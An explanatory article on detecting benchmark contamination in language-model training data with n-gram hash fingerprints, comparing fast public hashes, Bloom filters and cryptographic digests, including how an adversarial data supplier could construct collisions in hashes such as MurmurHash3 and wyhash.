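# Hash fingerprints for finding benchmark copies in training data, with honest and with adversarial suppliers

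## What a contamination check does and what it asks of a hash

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure what a language model can do. A benchmark item is one of these questions or tasks, with its answer if it has one. Training data is contaminated when it contains benchmark items, either copied or rewritten. Developers search for the copied items by hashing. A program converts short pieces of every benchmark item into numbers, does the same to the training text, and looks for matching numbers. The kind of hash function needed depends a good deal on who supplied the text.

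Copies inflate scores because training adjusts a language model to better predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training texts. If a question and its answer appear often enough in those texts, the model can give the answer from memory, and its score no longer shows whether it could have worked the answer out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) audited four public base models, which have had general training on text but no tuning to follow instructions. The auditors gave each model a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and counted the other items from the same test that it wrote out in full. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the reference solutions and, in one problem, the original misspelling "examble". When the auditors marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks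 fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The 16.6-point drop is only a rough estimate of the inflation. It may be too high because the model could perhaps have solved some of the reproduced items unaided, or too low because items it had memorized but did not reproduce kept their credit.

Contamination can also lead evaluators to abandon a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leakage into training data and faulty tests as the reasons for dropping what had been a standard test of software engineering.

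*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open language models, lists several sources of benchmark copies in a corpus: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data generated from benchmark problems, and public datasets that still include their test questions. A purchased dataset can carry copies from any of these sources, and the buyer usually knows less about how it was assembled. The share of affected text is small. The K2 Team found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and even in the worst of its datasets only 0.026% of documents matched. But a small share of the data can cover a fair part of a test. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 20,671 samples removed were about 0.09% of the models' post-training data but matched 6% of all the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

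A copy in the corpus does not always leave a trace in the finished model. In *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) planted benchmark questions in the training data of small models, up to 144 times each, and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on held-out ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Bordt and colleagues (2024) report that a model with 350 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, did 11 percentage points better on questions it had seen four times and 51 points better on those it had seen 144 times. The advantage fades as training continues on new text. A smaller model lost all of it, even for questions it had seen 144 times, after further training on five times the clean text recommended by the Chinchilla rule, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Many current models train for longer than that.

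This makes a stray copy early in a long run less worrying, but it doesn't justify skipping the check. When Bordt and colleagues cycled over the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, the model kept part of the advantage it had gained from the copies. Copies spread evenly through training had the most lasting effect, and copies of a popular benchmark probably arrive that way because it is quoted all over the web. Post-training data comes at the end, so there is little later text to weaken its effect. ERNIE did recite HumanEval, though the audit did not establish how many copies its corpus held or how late they came.

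### One question through the check

A benchmark might contain the question "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 27, but in this invented example the check uses only the question.

The program first normalises the text so that trivial differences of form do not matter. *MiST* (2026), on training models for cybersecurity, describes a common way to do this, which is to convert everything to lower case and remove everything except letters and digits. If the spaces between words are kept, the result is "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls how many rolls are left". Other languages need more normalisation; for Arabic, *Jais 3* (2026) also merges variant spellings of the same letters, both in the benchmark and in the text being scanned.

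Next the program cuts the question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The question has 18 words, so with n = 8 it has 18 − 8 + 1 = 11 n-grams, each starting one word after the previous one. The first is "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls", the second is "baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each", and the eleventh is "sells 45 rolls how many rolls are left".

A hash function then turns each 8-gram into a number of, say, 64 bits, called its fingerprint. The program stores each fingerprint in an index with the name of the item it came from, and does this for every item of every benchmark on the list. Fingerprints are short and all the same length, so the index stays small and lookups are quick.

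The program then begins the long step of scanning the training corpus. It normalises each document exactly as it normalised the benchmark, slides an eight-word window along the text one word at a time, hashes the words in the window and looks up the hash. It would find all eleven of the question's fingerprints in a forum post that reads "Homework help!! A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, and sells 45 rolls. How many rolls are left?" It would find two of them on a bakery's website that has the sentence "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each morning".

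The program divides the number of matches by the number of 8-grams in the item. The forum post scores 1 and the bakery text about 0.18, so a threshold of 0.5 removes only the forum post. Developers commonly drop the whole document, as the K2 Team did, rather than only the matching passage.

Without a threshold, stock phrases cause trouble. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, includes an audit that flagged three of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark. On inspection the shared 8-grams were phrases like "find the value of x such that". Developers draw the line in quite different places:

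| Report | Unit compared | When a document or sample goes |
|---|---|---|
| *MiST* | 13-gram | one shared 13-gram |
| *Rufus-Air* (2026) | about 20 eight-word phrases from each item | at least half of one item's phrases |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8-token n-gram, then extended token by token | a score of 0.85 or more, with rare n-grams counting for more |

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which settings catch the copies that raise a model's score. For seven models and 13 benchmarks, they compared each model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the questions a given check passed as clean. A larger gap suggests that the check is catching copies that helped. By that standard, checks missed contamination when they used values of n above 8 or ignored strings that were rare in the training data. Counting only the longest matching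 passage worked better than adding up scattered matches. The comparison is correlational, since flagged questions could simply be easier, but it covers more settings than any single developer's report.

It also matters whether n counts words or tokens. *Jais 3* reports that one widely used tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) averages 4.17 tokens per Arabic word. An 8-token n-gram would then span fewer than two words on average, and two-word runs often match ordinary prose.

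### Hash functions and collisions

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same value. Two different inputs with the same value are a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than values. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 4 × 10³⁷ different eight-word runs, nearly all of them nonsense, while a 64-bit hash has only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, so an average of about 2 × 10¹⁸ runs share each value. The important property of a hash is how hard its collisions are to find.

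Cryptographers distinguish three kinds of difficulty. A function that maps each person to their birthday illustrates the differences.

*Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. Birthdays, treated as hashes of people, lack this property. In a room of 23 people, the odds are better than even that some pair shares a birthday, because any pair counts. For the contamination check, a collision is any two different 8-grams with the same fingerprint, and whoever is searching may choose both.

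*Second-preimage resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find another input with the same fingerprint as a given one. The search is like looking for someone who shares Maria's birthday, which takes about 253 other people for an even chance of success. In the check, the given input might be "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls", and the searcher would look for a different phrase with the same fingerprint.

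*Preimage resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find an input that hashes to a given value. The task is like being given a date, such as 14 March, and having to find a person born that day. In a contamination check, someone attempting this would have a fingerprint but not the benchmark, and would look for text that produces that fingerprint.

A hash is a function, so equal inputs always give equal hashes, whether the hash is weak or strong. If the index holds the fingerprint of "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls" and a training document contains those eight words, the program computes the same number again and finds it in the index, even if other texts share that number. A collision therefore cannot hide a verbatim copy from a direct lookup. It can only add a false match, which happens when a clean 8-gram has a value that is already in the index.

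The guarantee holds only if the program uses the same hash function, normalisation, and seed or key (if the function takes one) for the benchmark and the training data, and the index keeps every fingerprint. When these conditions are met, any missed copy is due to another step. The threshold may be too high, n may be too large, or the wording may have changed. An item may also be too short. For example, "What is 7 times 8?" has only five words, so it yields no 8-gram.

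The harm from a false match depends on the threshold. In the baker example, the program removes a document only if it matches at least six of the eleven fingerprints, so one chance collision does no harm. Under a rule like the one in *MiST*, where a single shared n-gram is enough, one collision could make the program remove a clean document if it compared only hashes. Comparing the underlying text would reveal the error.

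### Who supplies the data

An honest supplier tries to keep benchmark items out and is open about where the text came from. Some copies get in anyway, perhaps in a forum thread that quotes an exam question. A careless supplier doesn't try to keep them out, and may pass on a dataset that still contains the test questions or generate practice problems from a benchmark, so it will probably deliver more copies. Neither supplier picks text with the hash function in mind, so collisions in their data happen only by chance.

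With chosen data, the supplier wants the check to go wrong and, if the hash is public, can compute fingerprints privately and select or write text to suit. The supplier might want to get benchmark copies past the check, since a dataset that raises scores is easier to sell. The aim might also be sabotage, either by getting clean documents thrown out or by making the scan very slow. It can be hard for an outsider to tell carelessness from intent, and ERNIE's recitations would fit either.

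Hash designers seldom write about benchmark contamination, so anyone choosing a hash for this job has to apply their results from work on databases, networks and file storage. One of the four main views is that a fast public hash is enough, because verbatim copies always produce matching fingerprints, and chance collisions are rare and do little harm. People who trust their suppliers less would accept the extra overhead of a full-length cryptographic digest, the output of a function such as SHA-256, so that nobody can feasibly construct a collision. Others favor a keyed hash, whose output depends on a secret key, because a supplier who cannot compute the fingerprints cannot construct text to match them. And some think the choice of hash hardly matters, since n-gram filters miss reworded items whatever the hash, as Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Contamination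 Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*.

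## The case for a fast public hash

Fast public hashes such as xxHash and MurmurHash are not guaranteed to resist deliberate collisions. But a collision can only flag clean text, not hide a verbatim copy, so with honest suppliers the case for these hashes depends on how often collisions happen by chance. Standard hash-table arithmetic gives a good estimate of this rate, which is almost zero with 64-bit fingerprints.

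### How many accidental matches to expect

Suppose the corpus contains N n-grams, the index holds M different fingerprints, and each fingerprint has b bits. There are 2ᵇ possible values, and M of them are in the index. If the hash spreads ordinary text evenly, a clean n-gram has a chance of M/2ᵇ of landing on one of those. Over the whole corpus, the expected number of false matches is

N × M / 2ᵇ

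Averages add up even when events depend on one another, so it doesn't matter that neighbouring n-grams share most of their words. The formula treats every n-gram in the corpus as clean, including the real copies, but these are rare, so it overstates the total only very slightly.

Take a corpus of 10¹³ n-grams, about one for each token in a ten-trillion-token corpus. Let the index hold 10⁷ fingerprints, which is what 100,000 benchmark items would yield at 100 n-grams each. Then N × M is 10²⁰, and the rest depends on the width of the fingerprint:

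| Width | Possible values | Expected false matches | Space for the fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 40 MB |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 | 80 MB |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 160 MB |

With a 32-bit hash, about one clean n-gram in 430 falsely matches an entry in the index. A document with 1,000 clean n-grams would have 2.3 false matches on average, and around 90% of such documents would have at least one. A check that removes a document for a single match would therefore discard most of the corpus. A 64-bit hash produces about five false matches in ten trillion lookups. With a 128-bit hash, a developer would have to repeat the scan about 3 × 10¹⁸ times to expect one false match.

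With a 64-bit hash, checking a corpus ten times larger against ten times as many fingerprints would give about 540 false matches. That is still very few for a corpus of that size, and each extra bit would halve the number.

The number of false matches can also vary widely around the average, because N counts every occurrence of an n-gram and some phrases, such as those in cookie notices and licence texts, occur millions of times. If one of those phrases happened to collide with a benchmark fingerprint, every copy of it would match. Most scans would therefore produce fewer than five false matches, but a very unlucky one would produce a great many. The developer can easily check for collisions by hashing the flagged passages and the benchmark again with a different seed. Any match that disappears was a collision.

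All of these figures count single n-grams, but many checks remove a document only when it matches a good part of one item. The invented question about the baker in the previous section has eleven fingerprints, and its rule called for at least six matches. Suppose every item were like that one, every document had 1,000 n-grams, and the hash had only 32 bits. The chance that one clean n-gram hits any of a given item's eleven fingerprints is 11/2³², or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, so a document averages 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ hits on that item. The chance of six or more is roughly (2.6 × 10⁻⁶)⁶/720, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. Multiplying by 10¹⁰ documents and about 900,000 items gives an expected 4 × 10⁻²¹ wrongly removed documents in the whole corpus. (This assumes that the collisions are independent, which is reasonable if the program hashes each window of text afresh.)

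A threshold can make even a hash with too few bits safe for long items, but it doesn't help with very short ones. A question of exactly eight words has only one 8-gram, so a single collision makes it a perfect match. Short items are therefore a good reason to prefer 64 bits to 32, whatever the threshold.

Speed is also part of the case, but it matters less than one might expect. Each extra nanosecond per hash adds 10¹³ nanoseconds to the scan, or about 2.8 hours on one processor core. A hash that took 100 nanoseconds longer would add about 280 core-hours, which a large developer would hardly notice. Memory would not be much of an obstacle either, since 256-bit fingerprints would need only 320 MB. The better argument for the fast hash is that a stronger one would add almost no protection against accidents.

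### Bloom filters

Some tools save memory by replacing the list of fingerprints with a Bloom filter, a compact bit array used to test whether an item is in a set. Every bit starts at zero. To add an n-gram, the program applies k hash functions to it, each of which picks a position in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up an n-gram, the program computes its k positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is zero, the n-gram was never added. If all k bits are one, the n-gram is probably in the set, but other n-grams may together have set those bits.

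Its size follows from the false-match rate the developer will tolerate. The most economical filter has about half its bits set to one, so a clean n-gram passes all k checks with probability p = (1/2)ᵏ. Reaching a given p takes k = log₂(1/p) hash functions, and the number of bits per stored item is

k / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × log₂(1/p)

For a false-positive rate of p = 10⁻⁸, the filter needs 27 hash functions and about 38 bits per item, or 48 MB for ten million n-grams. The scan makes 10¹³ lookups, so even at this rate the filter would produce about 100,000 false matches.

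To match the five false matches that 64-bit fingerprints give, a Bloom filter would need a false-positive rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which takes about 59 bits per stored n-gram. That is only 8% less space than a bare list of fingerprints, though the real saving is somewhat larger because a hash table needs spare room to work quickly. But a Bloom filter doesn't record which benchmark item an n-gram came from, so the program can't work out how much of any one item a document contains. The filter seems better suited to a first pass. Since half its bits are zeros, the program can reject most clean n-grams after checking one or two positions, then look up the rest in an exact index.

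*The big friendly filter*, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a Bloom filter, mainly to remove duplicates. To find benchmark copies, a user can load a test set into the filter, then check the corpus against it without adding anything more to the filter. The user has to estimate the number of n-grams when creating the filter, and the documentation advises guessing high because a filter that receives more n-grams than planned will flag more clean text.

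### Comparing the text after a match

A developer can get rid of hashing errors by checking the words. With each fingerprint, the index stores the benchmark item's number and the n-gram's starting position. When a document's n-gram matches a fingerprint, the program fetches the benchmark's words from that position and compares them with the document's, using normalised text for both. If they differ, it discards the match. If several benchmark n-grams share a fingerprint, it checks each one.

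The result is then correct with any hash, because the lookup finds every copied n-gram and the comparison throws out everything else, including deliberate collisions. A better hash only reduces the number of wasted comparisons. In the running case, 64-bit fingerprints cause about five wasted comparisons. Even 32-bit fingerprints would be bearable, since their 2.3 × 10¹⁰ wasted comparisons would take about 40 minutes on one core at 100 nanoseconds each. Storing the benchmark text would add tens of megabytes to the index.

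The ability to compare suspected copies with the benchmark's text is perhaps the strongest point in favour of a fast public hash, because it makes the choice of hash a question of running time. Someone who has only a list of fingerprints, perhaps because the benchmark is private, cannot make this comparison and has to rely on the width of the fingerprints.

A program can also search without fingerprints. A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a program can find any string by binary search, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. An FM-index supports similar searches in compressed form. Either index can find a whole question or any fragment of it, with no collisions and no fixed n.

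The index is much larger because it covers the corpus instead of the benchmark. Ten trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 40 terabytes of text. An index half that size would take 20 terabytes, about 250,000 times as much as ten million 64-bit fingerprints, and someone has to build it before the first search. Building it makes more sense for a corpus that many people will search over several years. When a new benchmark appears, they can search for its items immediately, while a developer with a fingerprint index has to scan the whole corpus again. For a single check before a training run, fingerprints plus a comparison of the text give the same list of shared n-grams with a far smaller index.

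### What developers use

Ai2's decon is one of the better documented tools. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open language models, explains how it works. The program first splits each benchmark item into a question and, where they exist, an answer and a background passage. It gives every n-gram a 64-bit hash. One table converts the hash to a 32-bit serial number, and another lists the items that contain the n-gram. Nearly all lookups fail, so they can end quickly at the first table.

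The program then looks up a sample of the n-grams in each training document. At the first hit it moves outwards in both directions, tracking which items still match and dropping an item after 11 misses, so a copy with a few words changed can still count. It adds up the rarity weights of the matched n-grams and divides by the total for the item, so stock phrases contribute little. It also requires stronger matches for short texts, and for an item with a question and an answer it normally gives the question 75% of the weight. Because it samples, it could in principle miss a very short copy, whichever hash it used.

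Decon compares only hashes, never the text, so it can't recognise a collision. Ettinger and colleagues argue that a substantial overlap of n-grams is unlikely to arise by chance, and they report seeing no such cases in practice. That observation alone is fairly weak evidence, because somebody would have to notice a collision while reading the flagged passages. But the arithmetic supports their argument, since there are hardly any single collisions at 64 bits, and a long item would need many at once to get a high score by chance.

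The K2 Team used a modified decon for *K2-Horizon*, raising the n-gram length for questions from the default of 5 tokens to 8. It scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed documents only for the 18 on which it reports results. About 87% of the matches it removed scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly complete copies. Chance collisions could not plausibly produce such high scores, except for items with only one or two n-grams. The team describes an index of hashed n-grams but doesn't specify the hash function or its width, which is presumably still 64 bits.

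Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) also used decon in *FLUX*, a method for preparing web text. They checked about 62 million documents, or 60 billion tokens, against nine benchmarks and flagged 243. They don't give a hash or width either. If they used decon's usual 64 bits, the expected number of accidental n-gram matches would be only about 0.03, even with an index of ten million fingerprints, which is probably more than nine benchmarks would yield. At 32 bits it would be about 140 million.

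In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built their own contamination check for an openly licensed training dataset. It removes common English words before cutting the text into 13-grams, filters out exam instructions and other boilerplate, and hashes what remains. A document counts as contaminated if it shares at least three different 13-grams with a benchmark and these make up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams. The check flagged 0.142% of the 345,697,271 documents scanned. The method description doesn't give the hash function or its width.

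Collisions can't hide copies, except at one step in that method. Before the scan, the program deletes from the test-set index every hash that also occurs in the benchmark's training split, which developers are free to train on. If a training n-gram collides with a different test n-gram, the program deletes the test n-gram's fingerprint, and the scan can't find it. With 10⁸ training n-grams and 10⁷ test fingerprints, we would expect about 0.00005 such losses at 64 bits and about 230,000 at 32 bits. Comparing the text before deleting a hash would prevent these losses at any width.

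NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data, keeps benchmark n-grams of up to 13 words in a dictionary, according to its documentation, *Downstream Task Decontamination*. The documentation doesn't mention a hash, but a Python dictionary looks up a key by its hash and then checks that the key equals the stored one. If the keys are the n-grams themselves, as the documentation suggests, this check compares the text, so hash collisions can't cause false matches.

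| Source | N-grams | Hash function | Width | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | adjustable, in tokens | not stated | 64 bits | no |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens for questions | not stated | not stated | not described |
| Gowtham and colleagues | not stated | not stated | not stated | not described |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 13 words after filtering | not stated | not stated | not described |
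| NVIDIA | up to 13 words | not stated | not stated | apparently, through the dictionary |

None of the five specifies its hash function, and only one gives a hash width. Three of them rely on decon, so they are also less independent than they look. They show that developers consider this kind of check good enough for their own data, but they don't compare one hash with another. The missing widths matter more than the missing function names, because without them outsiders can't work out how many false matches to expect.

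### Shared wording causes more trouble

These developers do write at length about a different source of false matches, clean text that happens to use the same words as a benchmark. Decon uses rarity weights to avoid such matches, and *MixtureVitae* uses a boilerplate filter. NVIDIA's toolkit ignores any n-gram that matches more than ten times in the corpus, treating it as a common phrase.

Apertus 1.5 is a family of open models from Swiss universities. Its report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), lists what decontamination removed from each fine-tuning dataset. One multilingual dataset lost 60,367 of its 346,751 examples, or 17.41%, compared with 2.94% for all the datasets together. According to a footnote, false positives are common in multilingual data and account for most of this dataset's removals. A collection of instruction-following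 examples lost 6.68%, largely because its instructions resembled those in the benchmark IFEval, and some of these removals were also false positives.

The footnote doesn't specify whether wording or hashing caused the losses, but the other rows of the list make hashing an unlikely cause. Chance collisions would affect every dataset, roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Yet a dataset of 482,799 question-and-answer examples lost none, and another multilingual one lost only 47 of 219,223. Something about the wording of the first dataset must have triggered the check.

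One possible explanation is the problem already noted for Arabic, that an n-gram counted in tokens may span very few words. Xu and colleagues don't confirm this, and the contrast between the two multilingual datasets suggests that language alone doesn't explain the result.

Code has a similar problem because many programs contain the same routine lines. Nguyen and colleagues flagged 341,554 documents for the programming benchmark HumanEval and 303,558 for another, MBPP, and suggest that much of this was common code rather than code copied from the tests. When they removed every MBPP problem that shared a 13-gram with the training data, 331 of the 500 remained, and their model's score stayed at 0.38. They also trained a model without the three parts of the dataset that held 90% of the documents flagged for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its MMLU accuracy was about the same as that of the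 model trained on the full dataset.

Both results fit the idea that most of the matches were harmless, but they don't prove it. Bordt and colleagues' experiments on forgetting suggest that some documents could instead have been real copies whose benefit the model had lost by the end of training.

False matches from shared wording are hard to count exactly because someone has to judge case by case whether a passage is a copy. A footnote that attributes most of 60,367 removals to false positives implies at least 30,000 in a single fine-tuning dataset, while the running case gives about five from 64-bit collisions in a whole pretraining corpus. Replacing the fast hash with a cryptographic one would prevent the collisions but not the matches from shared wording, and comparing the text wouldn't prevent those either, because the words are the same.

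Developers can reduce these errors by giving common phrases less weight, requiring more of an item to match, or using longer n-grams, but each of these methods can miss real copies. Singh and colleagues found that values of n above 8 missed contamination that mattered, and NVIDIA's limit of ten matches could miss copies of a benchmark question because so many websites had quoted it.

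## The case for a full-length cryptographic digest

The estimate of five false matches in ten trillion lookups holds only when collisions happen by accident. A supplier who chooses the text can produce them on purpose, and some popular fast hashes make this very easy. A cryptographic digest makes deliberate collisions infeasible for anyone, provided the program keeps enough of the digest's length. The developer then doesn't have to guess how skilled or hostile a supplier might be. A cryptographic digest does take more computing time, though less than people tend to think.

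### Building a collision in MurmurHash3

The 32-bit version of MurmurHash3 keeps a 32-bit running value, which starts as the seed, and reads the input in four-byte blocks. It scrambles each block by multiplying it by a constant, rotating its bits and multiplying it by another constant. Then it XORs the scrambled block into the running value, flipping each bit of the running value where the block has a 1. Before the next block, it rotates the running value 13 places to the left, multiplies it by 5 and adds a constant. Each multiplication and addition keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the result.

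Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet, in *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, a conference talk from 2012, showed how to put a difference into the running value with one block and take it out again with the next. Suppose the first blocks of two inputs, once scrambled, differ only in bit 18 (counting from 0 at the low end), and the second blocks differ only in bit 31, the top bit. The two running values then go through these steps:

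| Step | Where the two running values differ |
|---|---|
| Start from the seed | nowhere |
| XOR in the first block | bit 18 |
| Rotate 13 places left | bit 31 |
| Multiply by 5 and add the constant | bit 31 |
| XOR in the second block | nowhere |

After the multiplication by five, the two values still differ only in the top bit, although multiplying usually spreads a difference to other bits. Flipping the top bit changes a number by 2³¹, and five times 2³¹ is 2 × 2³² + 2³¹. The 32-bit arithmetic discards the multiples of 2³², leaving a difference of 2³¹.

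The attacker can compute suitable blocks directly instead of searching for them. Both constants in the scrambling step are odd, and multiplication by an odd number is reversible in 32-bit arithmetic. So the attacker can pick two scrambled values with the right difference and run the scrambling backwards to get the blocks.

After these eight bytes the running values are equal again, so the attacker can do the same with the next eight. Each eight-byte stretch then has two versions, and the final hash is the same whichever one the attacker uses. With n stretches, the attacker gets 2ⁿ colliding inputs of 8n bytes each. For example, 20 stretches give about a million colliding inputs of 160 bytes.

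A secret seed doesn't help, because it only sets the starting value, and the differences cancel from any starting value. *[SekaiCTF 2022] Diffecient* (2022), a contestant's account of a hacking competition, demonstrates this. The target was a password database that kept its entries in a Bloom filter, using MurmurHash3 with 47 different seeds. The contestant could add one string and then had to find another that the filter would accept. The contestant took two colliding 16-byte strings from an archived copy of Aumasson and Bernstein's code, repeated each to reach the required 32 bytes, and found that the results collided under all 47 seeds.

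Doubling the strings worked, which surprised the contestant, because the running values are equal after the first 16 bytes and the second copy therefore cancels just as the first did. A Bloom filter of benchmark n-grams would have the same problem. The previous section's filter needed 27 hash functions to keep accidental matches rare, but if those were MurmurHash3 with 27 different seeds, one deliberate collision would get past all of them.

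Matching a specified hash value is no harder, because every operation that MurmurHash3 applies to the running value is reversible. An attacker can write most of a text freely, work backwards from the desired hash, and calculate the last four bytes that connect the two. Moore (2024), in *social @ 2024-11-05*, suggests giving a website's icon file the same MurmurHash3 value as an unrelated file to confuse security scanners. The same post recommends Orson Peters's article "Breaking CityHash64, MurmurHash2/3, wyhash, and more...", whose title suggests that many fast hashes have similar weaknesses.

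### CityHash64, wyhash and rapidhash

CityHash64 is a fast hash from Google with 64-bit values. *CityHash64 and Finding Collision Samples for it* (2012) gives pairs of colliding 16-character strings that its author found by a birthday search, which means hashing a great many strings until two have the same hash value. The search didn't use any weakness in CityHash64, so it would work equally well on any other public 64-bit hash.

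Aumasson and Bernstein found a weakness in CityHash64. Slides by Aumasson and colleagues list 19 strings, all 16 characters long and ending in "HASH!", that share the same CityHash64 value. Finding 19 strings with the same value by birthday search would take roughly 10¹⁹ hashes, or several centuries at a billion hashes per second.

A newer family of fast hashes is built around a step called MUM, for "multiply and mix", which multiplies two 64-bit numbers and then adds or XORs the upper and lower halves of the 128-bit product. *MUM-based hash functions*, an essay by the programmer who introduced the step, argues that such hashes should be fairly strong because it is difficult to find another input to the multiplication that gives the same result. The essay invites readers to try this with one factor fixed, as an exercise.

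But faster versions of these hashes use input data in both factors. The program XORs eight bytes of the input with a constant to get the first factor, and treats the next eight bytes similarly to get the second. If the first eight bytes equal the constant, the first factor is zero, and so is the product. The next eight bytes then have no effect on the hash, so all 2⁶⁴ of their possible values collide.

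vnmakarov (2016), in *mum-hash*, the code repository that goes with the essay, added a warning about this attack in November 2025, along with a fix that replaces a zero factor with a nonzero one. The fix makes the hash about 10% slower. According to the warning, the widely used hashes wyhash and rapidhash have the same flaw.

Some programmers knew of the problem earlier. *Fallback versions of the hash function are likely vulnerable to hash-flooding DoS*, a 2024 bug report on the programming language Go, describes it in a wyhash-based function that Go uses on machines without certain encryption instructions. The reporter wrote a short program whose inputs all hashed to zero. The function multiplies a factor containing the random seed by one the attacker controls, so an attacker who sets the second factor to zero makes the product zero whatever the seed is.

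Docs.rs' *museair 0.5.1*, the documentation of a competing hash, also describes wyhash and rapidhash as vulnerable to "blinding multiplication". A rival has an interest in pointing this out, but the repository's warning and the Go report support the claim. A copy of the rapidhash source code on Tangled, a code-hosting site, has an optional mode that adds protection to the multiplication step, but the default is the faster version without it.

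Docs.rs' *rapidhash 4.2.2* describes rapidhash as the fastest hash to pass every test in SMHasher and SMHasher3, two collections of tests for hash quality. The tests try many regular patterns and check how evenly the outputs spread, so passing them is good evidence that accidental collisions are rare, but little evidence that the hash can resist an attacker who has read the source code and picks an input to match one of its constants.

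### Whether these tricks work on ordinary text

The contamination check in the first section would alter the inputs of every published collision before hashing them. It keeps only letters and digits, but the MurmurHash3 inputs are raw bytes, the CityHash64 strings are full of punctuation, and the constants in Go's function contain bytes that don't occur in English letters or digits. A supplier would need collisions between runs of ordinary words, and it's not obvious that any of these methods can produce them.

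This is a real obstacle, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it. Its strength depends on whether the program hashes normalised words, raw text or token numbers, and nobody seems to have worked through the cases. Attackers may also find better tricks. In *UMASH*, which introduces another fast hash, Khuong (2020) remarks that security researchers seem to find seed-independent collisions "wherever they look". *Questioning the Criteria for Evaluating Non-Cryptographic Hash Functions* concludes that any hash function will struggle with some carefully chosen dataset. Its example is MurmurHash2, which did extremely well in a test that flipped single bits of the input. Someone could still make difficult data for it by running its mixing step backwards.

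### What SHA-256 and BLAKE3 offer

Cryptographers designed SHA-256 and BLAKE3 so that an attacker can do no better than guess. The outputs have 256 bits, so finding any collision should take about 2¹²⁸ trials, and finding an input with a given hash should take about 2²⁵⁶. No publicly known attack on either complete function lowers those figures enough to matter in practice.

No one has proved that SHA-256 can't be broken. Khuong is wary of security claims that amount to a list of failed attacks, and confidence in SHA-256 does rest on such a list. Still, cryptographers have been trying to break it for more than twenty years, with a strong career incentive to succeed, whereas fast hashes have often been broken soon after someone studied them seriously.

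This confidence can fail, as it did with older cryptographic hashes. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* finds that collision attacks eventually broke almost all of them, including MD5 and SHA-1, which were once standard choices. Researchers published colliding inputs for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, and NTU, a university in Singapore, describes the attacks on SHA-1 as practical. But almost none of the older functions were broken by preimage attacks, in which the attacker has to find an input that hashes to a given value.

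MD5 would probably still prevent a supplier from making a clean-looking phrase match an existing benchmark fingerprint, because somebody else's text has already fixed that value. It wouldn't prevent collisions if the supplier could choose both texts, perhaps by also contributing questions to the benchmark. A developer starting today has little reason to rely on this distinction, since BLAKE3 is fast and offers protection in both cases.

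### Length matters as much as design

Even an ideal hash function is easy to attack if its output is short, because anyone can compute a public hash as often as they like. With b bits of output, a birthday search finds some collision after about 2^(b/2) trials. Matching a fingerprint already in the index takes more work, but a large index gives the attacker many targets. If the index holds M fingerprints, each trial has an M/2^b chance of matching one, so the attacker needs about 2^b/M trials on average.

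With the ten million fingerprints of the running case and a machine that tries a billion texts per second, the figures are:

| Width | Trials to find any collision | Time | Trials to match one of 10⁷ fingerprints | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 6.6 × 10⁴ | 0.07 milliseconds | 430 | under a microsecond |
| 64 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds | 1.8 × 10¹² | 31 minutes |
| 128 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 3.4 × 10³¹ | 10¹⁵ years |
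| 256 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years | 1.2 × 10⁷⁰ | 4 × 10⁵³ years |

The 64-bit row applies to SHA-256 as much as to xxHash if the program keeps only 64 bits of the digest. It also applies when the text is made of ordinary words. A supplier could write a template with eight slots and list 34 words for each, which gives 34⁸ different phrases. That is about 1.8 × 10¹², roughly the number required. If the supplier chose the words with a little care, most of the phrases would be grammatical, and normalisation would not change them.

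To try this, the supplier has to know the fingerprints, which is easy when both the hash and the benchmark are public. Adding benchmarks to the index shortens the search, which would take about three minutes with 10⁸ fingerprints. Matching the fingerprint of one particular 8-gram is much harder. It would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ trials on average, or 585 years on one machine and seven months on a thousand.

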